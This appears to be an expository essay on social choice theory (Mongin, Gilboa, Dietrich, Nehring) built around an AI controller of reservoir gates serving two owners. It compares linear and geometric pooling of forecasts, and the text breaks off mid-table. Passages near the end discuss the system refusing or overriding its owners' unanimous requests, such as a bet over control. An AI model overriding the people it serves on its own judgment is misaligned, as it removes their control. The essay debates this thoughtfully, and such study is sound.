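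### An autocrat compared with Arrow's dictator

The person whom the group copies is called an autocrat. Unlike an Arrovian dictator, the autocrat need not be the same person at every profile. The owners could even toss a coin to choose whom the system copies. Hylland and Zeckhauser's dictator is closer to Arrow's because their theorem is about a rule rather than a single profile.

At a given profile, an autocrat has more control than Arrow's theorem requires. Arrow's theorem allows a rule that lets Ben break the dictator's ties, and such a rule can meet even the strong Pareto condition. Here expected utility has to be continuous, so Ben has no say even when Ada is indifferent. Suppose Ada doesn't care what color the warning light is, and Ben wants amber. If Ben's wish broke the tie, the system would prefer amber, but an arbitrarily small improvement for Ada under another color would reverse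 its choice. Single numbers for each act can't represent this pattern, because they would have to give amber a lead greater than zero yet smaller than any improvement for Ada.

### When a compromise is still possible

The four factors also show when two people can avoid a dictator. If their beliefs are the same, the third factor is zero, and the group can use Harsanyi's weighted sum. If their values are the same, the fourth is zero, and the group can average their beliefs. Suppose Ben adopts Ada's values but keeps his own forecast. With equal weights on their forecasts, the system acts on Ada's values and a 30% chance of a storm, and it follows every preference they share.

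The fourth factor is also zero if the two people's values are exactly opposed. Suppose each of Ben's utilities is minus Ada's, and give Ada's expected utility a weight of 3 and Ben's a weight of 1. Ada's utility for an outcome then has a total weight of 3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1 in a storm and 3 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1 without one. The system therefore acts on Ada's values as if the chance of a storm were 50%, although neither owner thinks a storm is that likely. Few people would call this a compromise, but it does respect the owners' shared preferences. For example, both prefer a bet that gives Ada's favourite outcome in a storm to a 30% chance of that outcome, Ada because she thinks the bet is more likely to produce it and Ben because he thinks the bet is less likely to.

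Larger groups have more room, because one person's preferences can fill the gap between the others'. Suppose Cleo's utility is always Ada's plus Ben's, and Cleo thinks there is a 60% chance of a storm. Give Ada a weight of 3, Ben 1 and Cleo 3. The weighted sum of their expected utilities is then exactly what we get from a 50% chance of a storm and this utility function:

U = 6 × Ada's utility + 4 × Ben's utility

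| Act | Ada (weight 3) | Ben (weight 1) | Cleo (weight 3) | Weighted sum | Expected value of U at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 76 | 20 | 144 | 680 | 680 |
| Hold | 60 | 90 | 110 | 600 | 600 |

The two columns on the right would match for every other act too. The system meets the strong Pareto condition, all three owners influence it, and none of them is an autocrat.

To exclude such cases, Mongin had to assume that a larger group is diverse in a technical sense. The group's values are diverse if nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. There is then a probability dictator, because anyone whose weight isn't zero must have the same belief as the group. The group's beliefs are diverse if nobody's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. There is then a utility dictator, because anyone whose weight isn't zero must have the group's values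 or their exact opposite, and at least one person must have the group's values. If both values and beliefs are diverse, the group must copy the belief and values of the same person.

This kind of diversity also guarantees some agreement, so the Pareto condition always applies to some choices. Mongin shows that if nobody's values are a weighted sum of the others', each person has a pair of lotteries on which they have a preference while everyone else is indifferent. If one of these pairs is picked at random, everyone would rather get the better lottery from it than the worse one, because this helps them if their own pair is picked and makes no difference to them otherwise.

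If Cleo also wants the warning light to be amber, and Ada and Ben don't care, Cleo's utility is no longer a weighted sum of theirs. Since the three owners also have different beliefs, only a dictator is left. In a large group, however, the assumption about values can't hold if there are too many people for the number of outcomes. Three outcomes, for example, allow only two utility functions that are independent in this sense. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a system that serves a thousand people and considers ten outcomes, unless the same result can be derived from the people's beliefs, which would take at least a thousand states.

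But being outside the theorem doesn't guarantee an acceptable compromise. In Cleo's case, the requirement to act on a single belief means Ada's weight has to be more than twice Ben's on these scales, whatever the owners think is fair. If someone's forecast changes, the permitted weights change too.

### Letting the group's values vary with the state

The remaining escape is to add up everyone's own expected utilities and accept the result, even if no single belief and utility function lie behind it. For an act that gives outcome x(s) in state s, one line of algebra describes this rule:

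a × EU(Ada) + b × EU(Ben) = Σₛ [a × P_Ada(s) × u_Ada(x(s)) + b × P_Ben(s) × u_Ben(x(s))]

If a and b are positive, the left side rises whenever one owner's expected utility rises and the other's doesn't fall, so the rule meets every form of the Pareto condition. The right side adds up one number for each state, as an expected utility does, but the number for an outcome depends on the state. The earlier table gives these numbers for Ada and Ben, which make a flood better than a drought only in dry weather. With equal weights, release scores 60 + 36 = 96 and hold scores 10 + 140 = 150.

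The group's utility is therefore state-dependent, even though neither owner's is. Ada always thinks a flood is worse than a drought, and Ben always thinks the opposite. The system sides with Ada in a storm because she thought a storm more likely than Ben did. Her values are weighted against his 0.4 to 0.2 in a storm and 0.6 to 0.8 without one. If the system follows this rule over time, it will give more weight to whichever owner makes better predictions.

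Mongin proved that such sums are the only solutions if the individuals and the group may all have state-dependent utilities. But he called this result unimpressive because the group no longer has a definite belief, since its preferences can't separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities. If a Bayesian is someone who has probabilities and acts on them, he wrote, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". Mongin and Pivato agree that this solution gives up something valuable along with the problem.

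Mongin then tested whether the escape would still work if the group had to have a definite belief. He used a method that Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983. This involves asking people which acts they would prefer if each state had a given probability. Their answers show how much each outcome is worth to them in each state, and once that is known, their ordinary preferences show their actual beliefs. A weakness Mongin noted is that people may be unable to make sense of being asked what they would prefer if they had someone else's beliefs.

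He assumed that the group also has such hypothetical preferences, and that it respects unanimity in both these and actual preferences. This brings much of the problem back. Suppose the system asks Ada and Ben what they would want if a storm had a 50% chance. With that shared belief, the system has to combine their utilities in the same proportions whether or not there is a storm. But the sum that respects their actual preferences gives Ada twice Ben's influence in a storm and three quarters of his influence otherwise. If their values differ enough in both states, the system can meet both requirements only by giving either Ada or Ben no weight.

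In larger groups, Mongin's result applies only to states in which people's values are diverse enough. In his example of two people on vacation, one cares whether they go rock climbing or canoeing in good weather, and the other cares whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither cares about these choices. The theorem can restrict the group's beliefs about different kinds of good weather, but it doesn't apply to bad weather. A group might therefore take its relative probabilities from one person for some states, its values from another for other states, and follow no simple pattern elsewhere. In another of Mongin's examples, with three people and three states, the group copies nobody's beliefs or values.

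Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, likewise found that a compromise between two people is possible only under very restrictive conditions, even when utilities may vary with the state of the world and we can identify them. Mongin concluded that allowing state-dependent utility weakens the impossibility but does not remove it.

Mongin's main objection to the simple sum is less troubling if the gate controller only has to choose acts. The sum ranks every act, its ranking is transitive, and it never goes against a preference the owners share. The controller doesn't need an official forecast, and if new evidence arrives, it can update Ada's and Ben's forecasts separately.

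More seriously, the sum violates statewise dominance, the principle that one act is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. The group prefers a certain drought to a certain flood, by 60 to 50. Suppose the alternative to release is an act that gives a flood if there is no storm, and a harvest with a 1% risk of flood if there is one. The group ranks release's outcome higher in both states. But release scores 96 and the other act scores 59.5 + 40 = 99.5, so the system would choose the other act.

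Mongin and Pivato report that this conflict is hard to avoid. Several researchers have dropped Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two acts doesn't depend on the states where they have the same outcome. But the impossibility remains as long as the individuals and the group satisfy statewise dominance, a much milder requirement. Many alternatives to expected utility theory include statewise dominance, so adopting one of them for the controller wouldn't help. The owners could instead let the system leave some acts unranked.

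Otherwise they have to choose between statewise dominance and the Pareto condition. Mongin had a "highly qualified" preference for limiting the Pareto condition to people's values for outcomes. He would not apply it to their preferences over acts, because those also depend on factual judgments that someone else may have good reason to question.

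## When unanimous agreement rests on conflicting reasons

The dictatorship results assume that a group follows every preference its members share. Ada and Ben both wanted the grazing contract, but only because each thought the other was wrong about the weather. Mongin called this spurious unanimity, where people agree on an option because their opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, describes two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. If a group may ignore agreements like these, it can avoid the dictatorship results.

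### Mongin's argument

Mongin wrote his paper in 1997, although a journal first published it eighteen years later. He imagined an observer who ranks options on society's behalf, and assumed that everyone is rational and can explain their preferences. His argument has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option isn't such a reason.
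3. The observer can use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, and can't add any other considerations.

The observer's reasons must therefore come from the people's own. The observer can adopt reasons that everyone shares, but choosing between conflicting reasons requires a further principle, which the third premise rules out. So agreement based on conflicting reasons doesn't oblige the observer to favour the option or to reject it.

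Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between L, a poor and traditional country, and its neighbour T, which is modernizing fast. Some people in L expect the bridge to bring in so many products, people and techniques from T that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The others think L is too small to interest T's businesses, so they expect a little more convenience and no threat to the old way of life, which they value. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the people of L agree, and they all do. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organization no case for funding it, because at least one of the two groups won't get what it wanted.

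The second premise is the doubtful one. Mongin defends it by pointing out that a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for them, and that a taste for books doesn't give anyone a claim on public money for libraries, even if everyone shares it. But these examples show only that other considerations can outweigh a preference. If everyone in L wants the bridge, refusing to build it will frustrate all of them, which seems at least some reason to build it.

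### A duel that both men expect to win

In a more dramatic example from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, although either can back out. Each is 85% sure of winning.

| Result | First man's utility | Second man's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man wins | 1 | −5 | −2 |
| No duel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
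| Second man wins | −5 | 1 | −2 |

Each man expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel, which is better than the 0 he gets from staying at home. An agent with the average of their beliefs and the average of their utilities expects −2, and would expect this whatever it believed about the men's chances, because their average utility is −2 whoever wins.

Each man wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83%. Their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so no single forecast could make both men want to fight. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

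They compare this with an example Howard Raiffa published in 1968, in which a decision-maker consults several experts. All the experts might prefer one option, while the average of their probabilities and the average of their utilities together favour another. Raiffa thought the decision-maker should go with the averages.

### How easily these cases arise

Mongin showed how to construct a spurious agreement whenever two people have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Ada prefers a drought to a flood, and Ben prefers a flood to a drought. We also need an event that one of them thinks is more likely than not and the other thinks is less likely. Both put the probability of a storm below 50%, so we shuffle a deck of cards and let E be the event that there is a storm or the top card is a heart. Ada gives E a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%, and Ben gives it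 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%.

| Act | If E happens | If E doesn't happen | Ada's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | drought | flood | 0.55 × 60 = 33 | 0.60 × 50 = 30 |
| b | flood | drought | 0.45 × 60 = 27 | 0.40 × 50 = 20 |

Both prefer a. Ada thinks it will probably cause a drought, and Ben thinks it will probably cause a flood. We could replace the heart with any card event that has a chance between one sixth and three eighths. Savage's axioms let us divide events as finely as we like, so there are infinitely many such cases, however small the difference in beliefs.

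Mongin suspected that the problem would also arise for people who don't maximize expected utility. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) confirms this for people who consider a set of probabilities possible, and shows that it can happen even when they all have the same set. Suppose Ada and Ben both put the chance of a storm somewhere between 40% and 60%, and each judges an option by the least favourable figure. They could both prefer a coin flip between drought and flood to an option that brings drought if there is a storm and flood if there isn't, Ada because she worries that there won't be a storm and Ben because he worries that there will.

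The dictatorship proofs depend on these agreements. According to Mongin, the proofs must apply the Pareto condition to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one. For Dick and Jane, genuine agreements confined any compromise to the box between their positions, and their spurious agreement in preferring f to g then ruled out everything but their own two corners. If the group may disregard that spurious agreement, the average agent in the middle of the box becomes acceptable again.

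### Opposed tastes and opposed beliefs

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. An apple is worth two bananas to Alice, and a banana is worth two apples to Bob, so Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They bet their dollars on the price, and each expects to end up with about $1.33.

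The two trades are mathematically identical, but Alice and Bob will both enjoy their fruit, while Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil. Ann can be mistaken about the price of oil in a way that Alice can't be mistaken about which fruit she likes. Gilboa and colleagues accept that one can coherently treat subjective probabilities as only a way of representing people's choices, which would leave nothing for Ann to be wrong about. But they point out that people ask experts for probabilities and argue about which ones are reasonable, and that people don't treat tastes this way.

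Mongin's own argument also applies when people agree about the facts but disagree about values. In a second version of his example, everybody knows the bridge will end the old way of life in L and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want only the first effect and the "sentimentalists" want only the second. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both favor the bridge. Mongin holds that their agreement still doesn't bind the observer.

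This is harder to accept. Nobody in this version is wrong about what the bridge will do, and people support most compromises for the sake of different parts. If opposed reasons were enough to discredit an agreement, the gate controller couldn't rely on ordinary deals between its owners. The objection to spurious unanimity is much stronger when an agreement depends on contradictory beliefs.

### When people agree on a probability

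Perhaps the group could respect only those agreements in which everyone has the same view of which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. Mongin found that this restriction avoids the dictatorship result. But under this restriction, a group that maximizes expected utility must still think an event more likely than not whenever all its members do. Suppose everyone wants a certain prize and thinks E is more likely than not. They would all rather bet on E than against it, and for the same reasons, so the group must prefer that bet too.

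Mongin used an urn to show that the group shouldn't always follow its members in this way. Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Ada and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back. E is the event that they draw an even number of white balls between them, either zero or two.

Suppose both draw white. Ada reasons that the total will be even only if Ben also drew white, so she gives E a 10% chance, and Ben does the same. An observer who knows the set-up but hasn't seen either ball hears "10%" from both of them. Someone who had drawn black would have said 90%, so the observer can infer that both balls were white and that E has certainly happened, whereas averaging the two opinions would give E only a 10% chance.

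The same thing can happen with weather forecasts. Suppose both owners begin with a 10% chance of a storm, or odds of 1 to 9. Ada sees the barometer fall, and Ben sees clouds building over the hills. Suppose each sign is six times as likely if a storm is coming, and that once we know whether a storm is coming, neither sign makes the other more likely. Each owner's odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. Together, the two signs give odds of 36 to 9, or 80%. If both owners had looked at the same barometer, 40% would be right. A system that receives only the two forecasts can't tell whether the owners saw separate signs or the same one.

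This could reverse a unanimous instruction. If both owners had Ben's values, then at a probability of 40% each would tell the system to hold the water, by 80 to 40. At 80%, both would prefer to release it, by 80 to 60. So before a system combines people's opinions, it should find out what evidence those opinions are based on, combine that evidence, and work out what each person would think given all of it.

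### Aumann's agreement theorem

In Mongin's example, the observer's advantage disappears if Ada and Ben tell each other their probabilities. Each then realizes that the other drew white, and both become certain of E. Aumann (1976) proved more generally, in *Agreeing to Disagree*, that if two people begin with the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on different information. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

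To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ada's probability for an event is 40%. Take all the possibilities consistent with what is common knowledge, and group them by what Ada would have learned in each. Her probability is 40% in every group, so the shared prior must also give the event a 40% chance across all the groups together. If Ben's probability is also common knowledge, the same argument applies when we group the possibilities by what he would have learned, so his probability must be 40% too.

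Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as a four-sided die version of Aumann's counterexample shows. Ada learns whether the roll is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Each estimates the probability that the roll is either 1 or 4. If the roll is 1, Ada's probability is a half and Ben's is a third, and each can work out the other's. But Ben can't rule out a roll of 3, in which case Ada wouldn't know whether his probability was a third or 1. If Ben announces "a third", both know that the other knows the roll isn't a 4. If Ada then still says "a half", Ben can rule out 3 as well, and they agree on a half.

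A single exchange of probabilities may not be enough, because a probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with no idea how biased a coin is. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should give the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to exchange revised probabilities several times, so it would be quicker to share the results of the tosses.

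The theorem assumes a common prior. Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, which might count against this view, though they might also disagree because they suspect each other of bias. If priors differ, pooling the evidence won't remove every disagreement. The gate controller could update Ada's prior and Ben's prior on everything that either of them knows and still end up with two forecasts. Ada and Ben's agreement on a contract might still be spurious.

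### Consent and paternalism

So far we have treated agreement as evidence that an option is good, but it can also be a form of consent. Ann and Bill's agreement to bet doesn't show that either of them will profit, but they may still make the bet because they are risking their own money.

In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) treats the ex ante Pareto condition as a way of respecting people's autonomy. He finds the condition dubious when people have false beliefs, or much less evidence than the person deciding for them, though he notes that a firm opponent of paternalism would defer to them even then. He finds it very hard to resist when everyone is rational and shares the same beliefs and evidence.

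In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012), Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against always following unanimous agreement, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In their example, two children will go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable impairment (utility 0.8). The other would give one child perfect sight (1) and the other a severe impairment (0.65), with equal chances for each. The second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so a guardian who didn't know the result would choose it. But one child is certain to lose, and a fully informed guardian of that child would object. A stranger who gives enough extra weight to the worse-off child would side with that guardian, whichever child lost. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that the stranger should use the first medicine. They chose children so that respect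 for autonomy wouldn't affect the example. The argument would be less persuasive if two informed adults had asked for the gamble.

Overriding a shared wish also causes practical problems. If the gate controller rejects the grazing contract, Ada and Ben can sign it without the system, and they may stop trusting the system with other decisions. To enforce its refusals, the system would need power over its owners that they have good reason not to give it.

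People may also need to agree on a procedure before they know who will benefit. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters considering an amendment. Supporters and opponents both believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone favors a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. Their agreement isn't evidence that the rule will serve them well, since at least one camp must be wrong. But if they knew how the rule worked when they accepted it, the losers have less reason to complain about the result.

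### Whose interests are at stake

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, offers a useful way to decide how much weight to give an agreement. Two people are considering an investment that will return ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10%.

| | First event | Second event | Both events | Decision |
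|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 10% | 9% | don't invest |
| Second person | 10% | 90% | 9% | don't invest |
| Group, averaging each event | 50% | 50% | 25% | invest |

Nehring assumes that the two have already heard all of each other's arguments. In the first case, they are business partners who will share the profits, and he thinks their joint refusal should stand. Overriding it would mean telling both partners that they ought to have different beliefs. A "pluralist" would reply that rational people can have different priors, so their disagreement doesn't show that either has made a mistake. A "liberal" would reply that people have a right to make mistakes with their own money.

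Now suppose the two are trustees who manage a fund for a child. The money isn't theirs, so they have no right to make mistakes with it, and their opinions matter only as information about what is best for the child. Nehring argues that the group may then reasonably act on the 25% and invest, although both trustees would refuse. He calls the first situation "shared self-interest" and the second "shared responsibility".

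The distinction is more convincing than the 25% figure. If the trustees multiply their two probabilities for each event and take the square root, they get 30% for each event and 9% for both, and they won't invest. Nehring also accepts that a single trustee with the same beliefs should refuse, so adding a second trustee who also wants to refuse can turn a refusal into an investment. He finds this somewhat paradoxical, and suggests that a group has a responsibility that we can't reduce to its members' responsibilities. But a trustee's duty to the child doesn't depend on which way of averaging is correct.

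Gilboa and colleagues make a similar distinction about financial bets. They can imagine someone arguing that people should be free to bet on their own beliefs, but not that a pension fund should be free to do the same with its members' savings.

### A gamble that every user wants

Suppose Ada and Ben ask the AI system to decide who controls the gates based on the number of storms next winter. If there are at least ten, the system will serve only Ada from then on. Otherwise, it will serve only Ben. Each values sole control at 1, the present arrangement at 0 and having no control at −5, and each is 85% sure of winning.

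As in the duel, their agreement is no evidence that the gamble is a good idea. But the system can't tell that from their instructions, because they would give the same ones if they shared a good reason. It needs to ask why they want the gamble and how likely they think each result is. It can then show them both all the evidence and point out that their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 170%. If they have the same prior and trust each other's reasoning, they can't both remain 85% sure of winning once their probabilities are common knowledge.

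Suppose the owners have heard everything and still want to go ahead. If the stake were a case of wine, the system would have little reason to refuse, because they would be risking only their own property. Giving up all future control is more serious, since the loser couldn't undo the mistake. The law already limits some choices of this kind. In a passage Mongin quotes, the economist Paul Samuelson observed that people can't sell themselves to consume more now. The system could reasonably propose a smaller stake or a one-season transfer of control.

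The owners' consent also doesn't cover the family that camps below the dam. If Ben wins, the system will hold the water more often, and the family will face more floods. Ada and Ben have a responsibility to the family, however willing they are to risk their own interests. If they were running the reservoir on behalf of a town, the whole gamble would be with other people's interests, and the system should refuse to let a bet between them decide who controls the gates.

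## Averaging beliefs and averaging values separately

Suppose the gate controller uses the average of Ada's and Ben's forecasts, 30%, and adds up their utilities for each outcome. A harvest is worth 200, a drought 60 and a flood 50. Release scores 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 60 = 102, and hold scores 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155, so the controller holds the water. Both owners influence its single belief and its single utility function. It will also turn down the grazing contract, which the owners want only because they disagree about the weather.

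If we accept that refusal, the dictatorship results no longer rule this system out. We still need to know which agreements it should respect, and whether a simple average is the right way to combine forecasts.

### Respecting agreement only where probabilities are agreed

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa and colleagues use a weaker requirement, the restricted Pareto condition, which applies only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts. Ada and Ben disagree about the probability of a storm but agree about the probability of drawing a given playing card. If they are both indifferent between two bets on a card, the group must be indifferent too. The condition doesn't cover bets on the weather, so the group may prefer one of those even when Ada and Ben are both indifferent.

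Suppose the individuals and the group all maximize expected utility in Savage's framework. Gilboa and colleagues proved that the group then meets the restricted condition if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its belief is a weighted sum of their beliefs, with the belief weights adding up to one.

The result about values follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because options with agreed probabilities are lotteries. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition never applies directly to an event whose probability people dispute. The proof of the belief result has two steps.

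First, suppose everyone gives an event a 50% chance. Each person is then indifferent between betting on it and betting against it, so the group must be too, which means the group also gives the event a 50% chance.

Next, suppose Ada thinks two events, E and F, are each 40% likely, and Ben thinks each is 20% likely. Suppose also that everyone, including the group, regards a coin flip as fair and unconnected to the events. Let G be the event that the coin lands heads and F happens, or lands tails and E doesn't happen. Ada gives G 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%, and Ben gives it 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%. The group must therefore also give G 50%, which is possible only if it thinks E and F are equally likely.

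So the group's probability for an event depends only on Ada's and Ben's probabilities for it. We can map this as we did for Harsanyi's theorem, with Ada's probability increasing to the east, Ben's to the north, and the group's as the height. Using coin flips to mix events shows that the surface is flat, and its slopes are the belief weights. Instead of coin flips, the published proof uses a theorem by the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, which guarantees that suitable events exist when beliefs can be divided finely enough.

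The restricted condition permits a dictator but doesn't require one. The system could give Ada all the weight for both beliefs and values. It could also take its beliefs from one person and its values from another, which the full Pareto condition ruled out. Gilboa and colleagues hoped this result would remove an excuse for neglecting minorities, since a ruling party might otherwise argue that nobody can represent a whole society.

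The weights can be negative. For example, twice Ada's forecast minus Ben's gives a 60% chance of a storm, which is higher than either of their forecasts. Slightly stronger conditions rule out negative weights. Under those conditions, the group also respects agreements between people who have the same values but different beliefs, although the restricted condition doesn't cover those agreements.

### What happens when news arrives

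A rational group also has to change its mind sensibly. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that a group with averaged beliefs doesn't. In his new version of the duel, a cautious man is afraid of dying and a reckless man isn't. Staying at home is worth 0 to both.

| | Utility if the cautious man wins | Utility if the reckless man wins |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious man | 1 | −5 |
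| Reckless man | 0 | 1 |
| Group (average) | 0.5 | −2 |

There are three possible states: the cautious man is stronger and would win, the reckless man is stronger and would win, or they are equally strong but the reckless man has a better weapon and would win.

The group can combine the men's beliefs in two ways. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of their probabilities for each state. Geometric pooling multiplies the two probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The square root is √(0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 0.357 for the first state, and about 0.087 and 0.265 for the other two. Dividing all three by their total of 0.708 gives the last row of this table.

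| Before the news | Cautious man stronger | Reckless man stronger | Better weapon | Expected utility of duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Reckless man | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Linear group | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.75 |
| Geometric group | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% | −0.74 |

Both men then learn that there is no better weapon.

| After the news | Cautious man stronger | Reckless man stronger | Expected utility of duel |
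|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man | 94.4% | 5.6% | 0.67 |
| Reckless man | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Linear group, averaging the new beliefs | 72.2% | 27.8% | −0.19 |
| Linear group, updating its old belief | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.08 |
| Geometric group, by either method | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0.01 |

If the linear group updates its old belief on this news, it favours a duel, but if it averages the men's new beliefs, it opposes one. The geometric group gets the same answer either way.

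The two methods differ in how they treat the odds. Before the news, the cautious man thought the first state was 17 times as likely as the second, and the reckless man thought they were equally likely. Ruling out the third state doesn't change either man's odds. Geometric pooling combines these odds directly, so the group's odds are √17, or about 4.1 to 1, both before and after the news. Linear pooling gives 5 to 1 before and 2.6 to 1 after, because the reckless man's opinion about the first two states had little weight when he gave them only 30% between them, and more once the news raised that to 100%.

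A group that changes its mind like this can lose whatever happens. Before the news, the linear group assigns a value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.05 to a commitment to fight if there is no better weapon, so it would give up something worth 0.04 to get that commitment. If there is a better weapon, it has wasted the 0.04. If there isn't, it then values the duel at −0.19 and would give up something more to cancel the commitment. Someone who controls when the group receives information could also steer its decisions by delaying the news.

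Adjusting the linear weights to fit the men's current beliefs and values doesn't solve the problem, because the same current beliefs could have come from many different earlier ones that needed different adjustments. Dietrich notes that this method still violates Bayes' rule unless the group's belief comes entirely from one person.

He then proved that geometric pooling is the only solution under these conditions:

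- The individuals and the group maximize expected utility.
- When everyone learns that an event has happened, the group's new preferences are the ones its old belief and values imply.
- If everyone has the same beliefs about everything, the group respects unanimous indifference.
- Small changes in people's preferences never make the group's preferences jump.

A rule meets these conditions exactly when it combines utilities in a weighted sum and beliefs in a weighted geometric average, with nonnegative belief weights that add up to one. The theorem assumes there is at least one state nobody rules out. It doesn't hold when there are exactly two states, because news that rules out one of them leaves nothing to average.

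Even with only two states, storm and no storm, the gate controller's forecast under linear pooling can depend on whether it averages before or after updating, because most evidence changes the odds without ruling out either state. Suppose the barometer falls, which is six times as likely if a storm is coming. Ada's forecast rises from 40% to 80%, and Ben's from 20% to 60%, for an average of 70%. If the system updates its old average of 30% instead, it gets 72%. Geometric pooling gives 29% before the barometer falls and 71% afterward, whether the system pools or updates first. The error from linear pooling is small here, but it can be larger in other cases.

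Another way to respond to people's opinions is to update on them as evidence. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) compares this with pooling for people who start from the same prior. Linear pooling can't match this updating except in trivial cases, but geometric pooling sometimes can.

Neither kind of average can replace combining the evidence. If two people each forecast 40%, both averages give 40%, even when the two saw separate pieces of evidence that together justify 80%.

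### Agreement that rests on earlier disagreements

Dietrich's second objection is to the restricted Pareto condition itself. People can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. In his example, everyone strongly believes that Brexit will harm the British economy, some because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. He calls an agreement based on such a belief "indirectly spurious".

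Suppose a trusting voter is 90% sure that the advisers warned of harm and 90% sure that whatever they said was right. A sceptical voter gives each claim only a 10% chance. Both voters treat the two questions as independent.

| | Warned, right | Warned, wrong | Denied, right | Denied, wrong | Total chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting voter | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 82% |
| Sceptical voter | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 82% |
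| Linear pooling | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% | 82% |
| Geometric pooling | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The restricted condition requires the group to accept the 82%, because everyone does. If somebody then looks up what the advisers said and finds that they warned of harm, the trusting voter's probability rises to 90% and the sceptic's falls to 10%. If the advisers denied it, the figures are reversed. The linear group therefore assigns 82% until someone checks, even though it will assign 50% whatever the advisers said. The geometric group assigns 50% throughout.

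Brandl gives a similar example in which people have different information. Two people initially think that three horses are equally likely to win a race. One then learns privately that horse 1 can't run, and the other learns that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 a 50% chance, so each is indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that pays the same amount if horse 1 or horse 2 wins. The restricted condition makes the group indifferent as well, although together they know that horse 3 will win. Linear pooling gives horse 3 a 50% chance, while geometric pooling gives it 100% because one person assigns zero probability to horse 1 and the other assigns zero to horse 2.

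Brandl points out that the problem disappears if the two can talk and want to help each other. A designer doesn't have to wait for them to talk. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) observe in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that anyone who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition can already see what each person has ruled out.

### Two drawbacks of geometric pooling

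The zeros that help in the horse race can also do harm. If Ben says a storm is impossible, the geometric system gives it a probability of zero, whatever Ada thinks. Reducing Ben's weight doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Later evidence doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds, and any multiple of zero is zero. If Ada is certain there will be a storm, every state gets a zero and the system has no belief.

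This veto is reasonable if people assign zero probability only when they have proof. Dietrich assumes that they never rule out the true state, since nobody can have conclusive evidence against the truth. On that assumption, the group is right to adopt one member's discovery. If only Ben learns that a horse can't run, the group's belief changes exactly as it would if everyone had learned it.

But people also say "zero" when they mean "very unlikely", and Ben could say it just to keep the gates closed. A designer could reject any forecast below 0.1%. If Ben then said 0.1% and Ada said 40%, the system would put the chance of a storm at about 2.5%. Ben's extreme forecast would still have a large effect, but the system could correct its estimate as evidence came in.

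The other drawback is that the result depends on how finely we divide the states. If the only states are storm and no storm, geometric pooling of 40% and 20% gives 29%. Suppose we split storms into those from the west and those from the east. Ada thinks any storm has a 90% chance of coming from the west, and Ben thinks it has a 90% chance of coming from the east.

| | Storm from the west | Storm from the east | No storm | Total chance of a storm |
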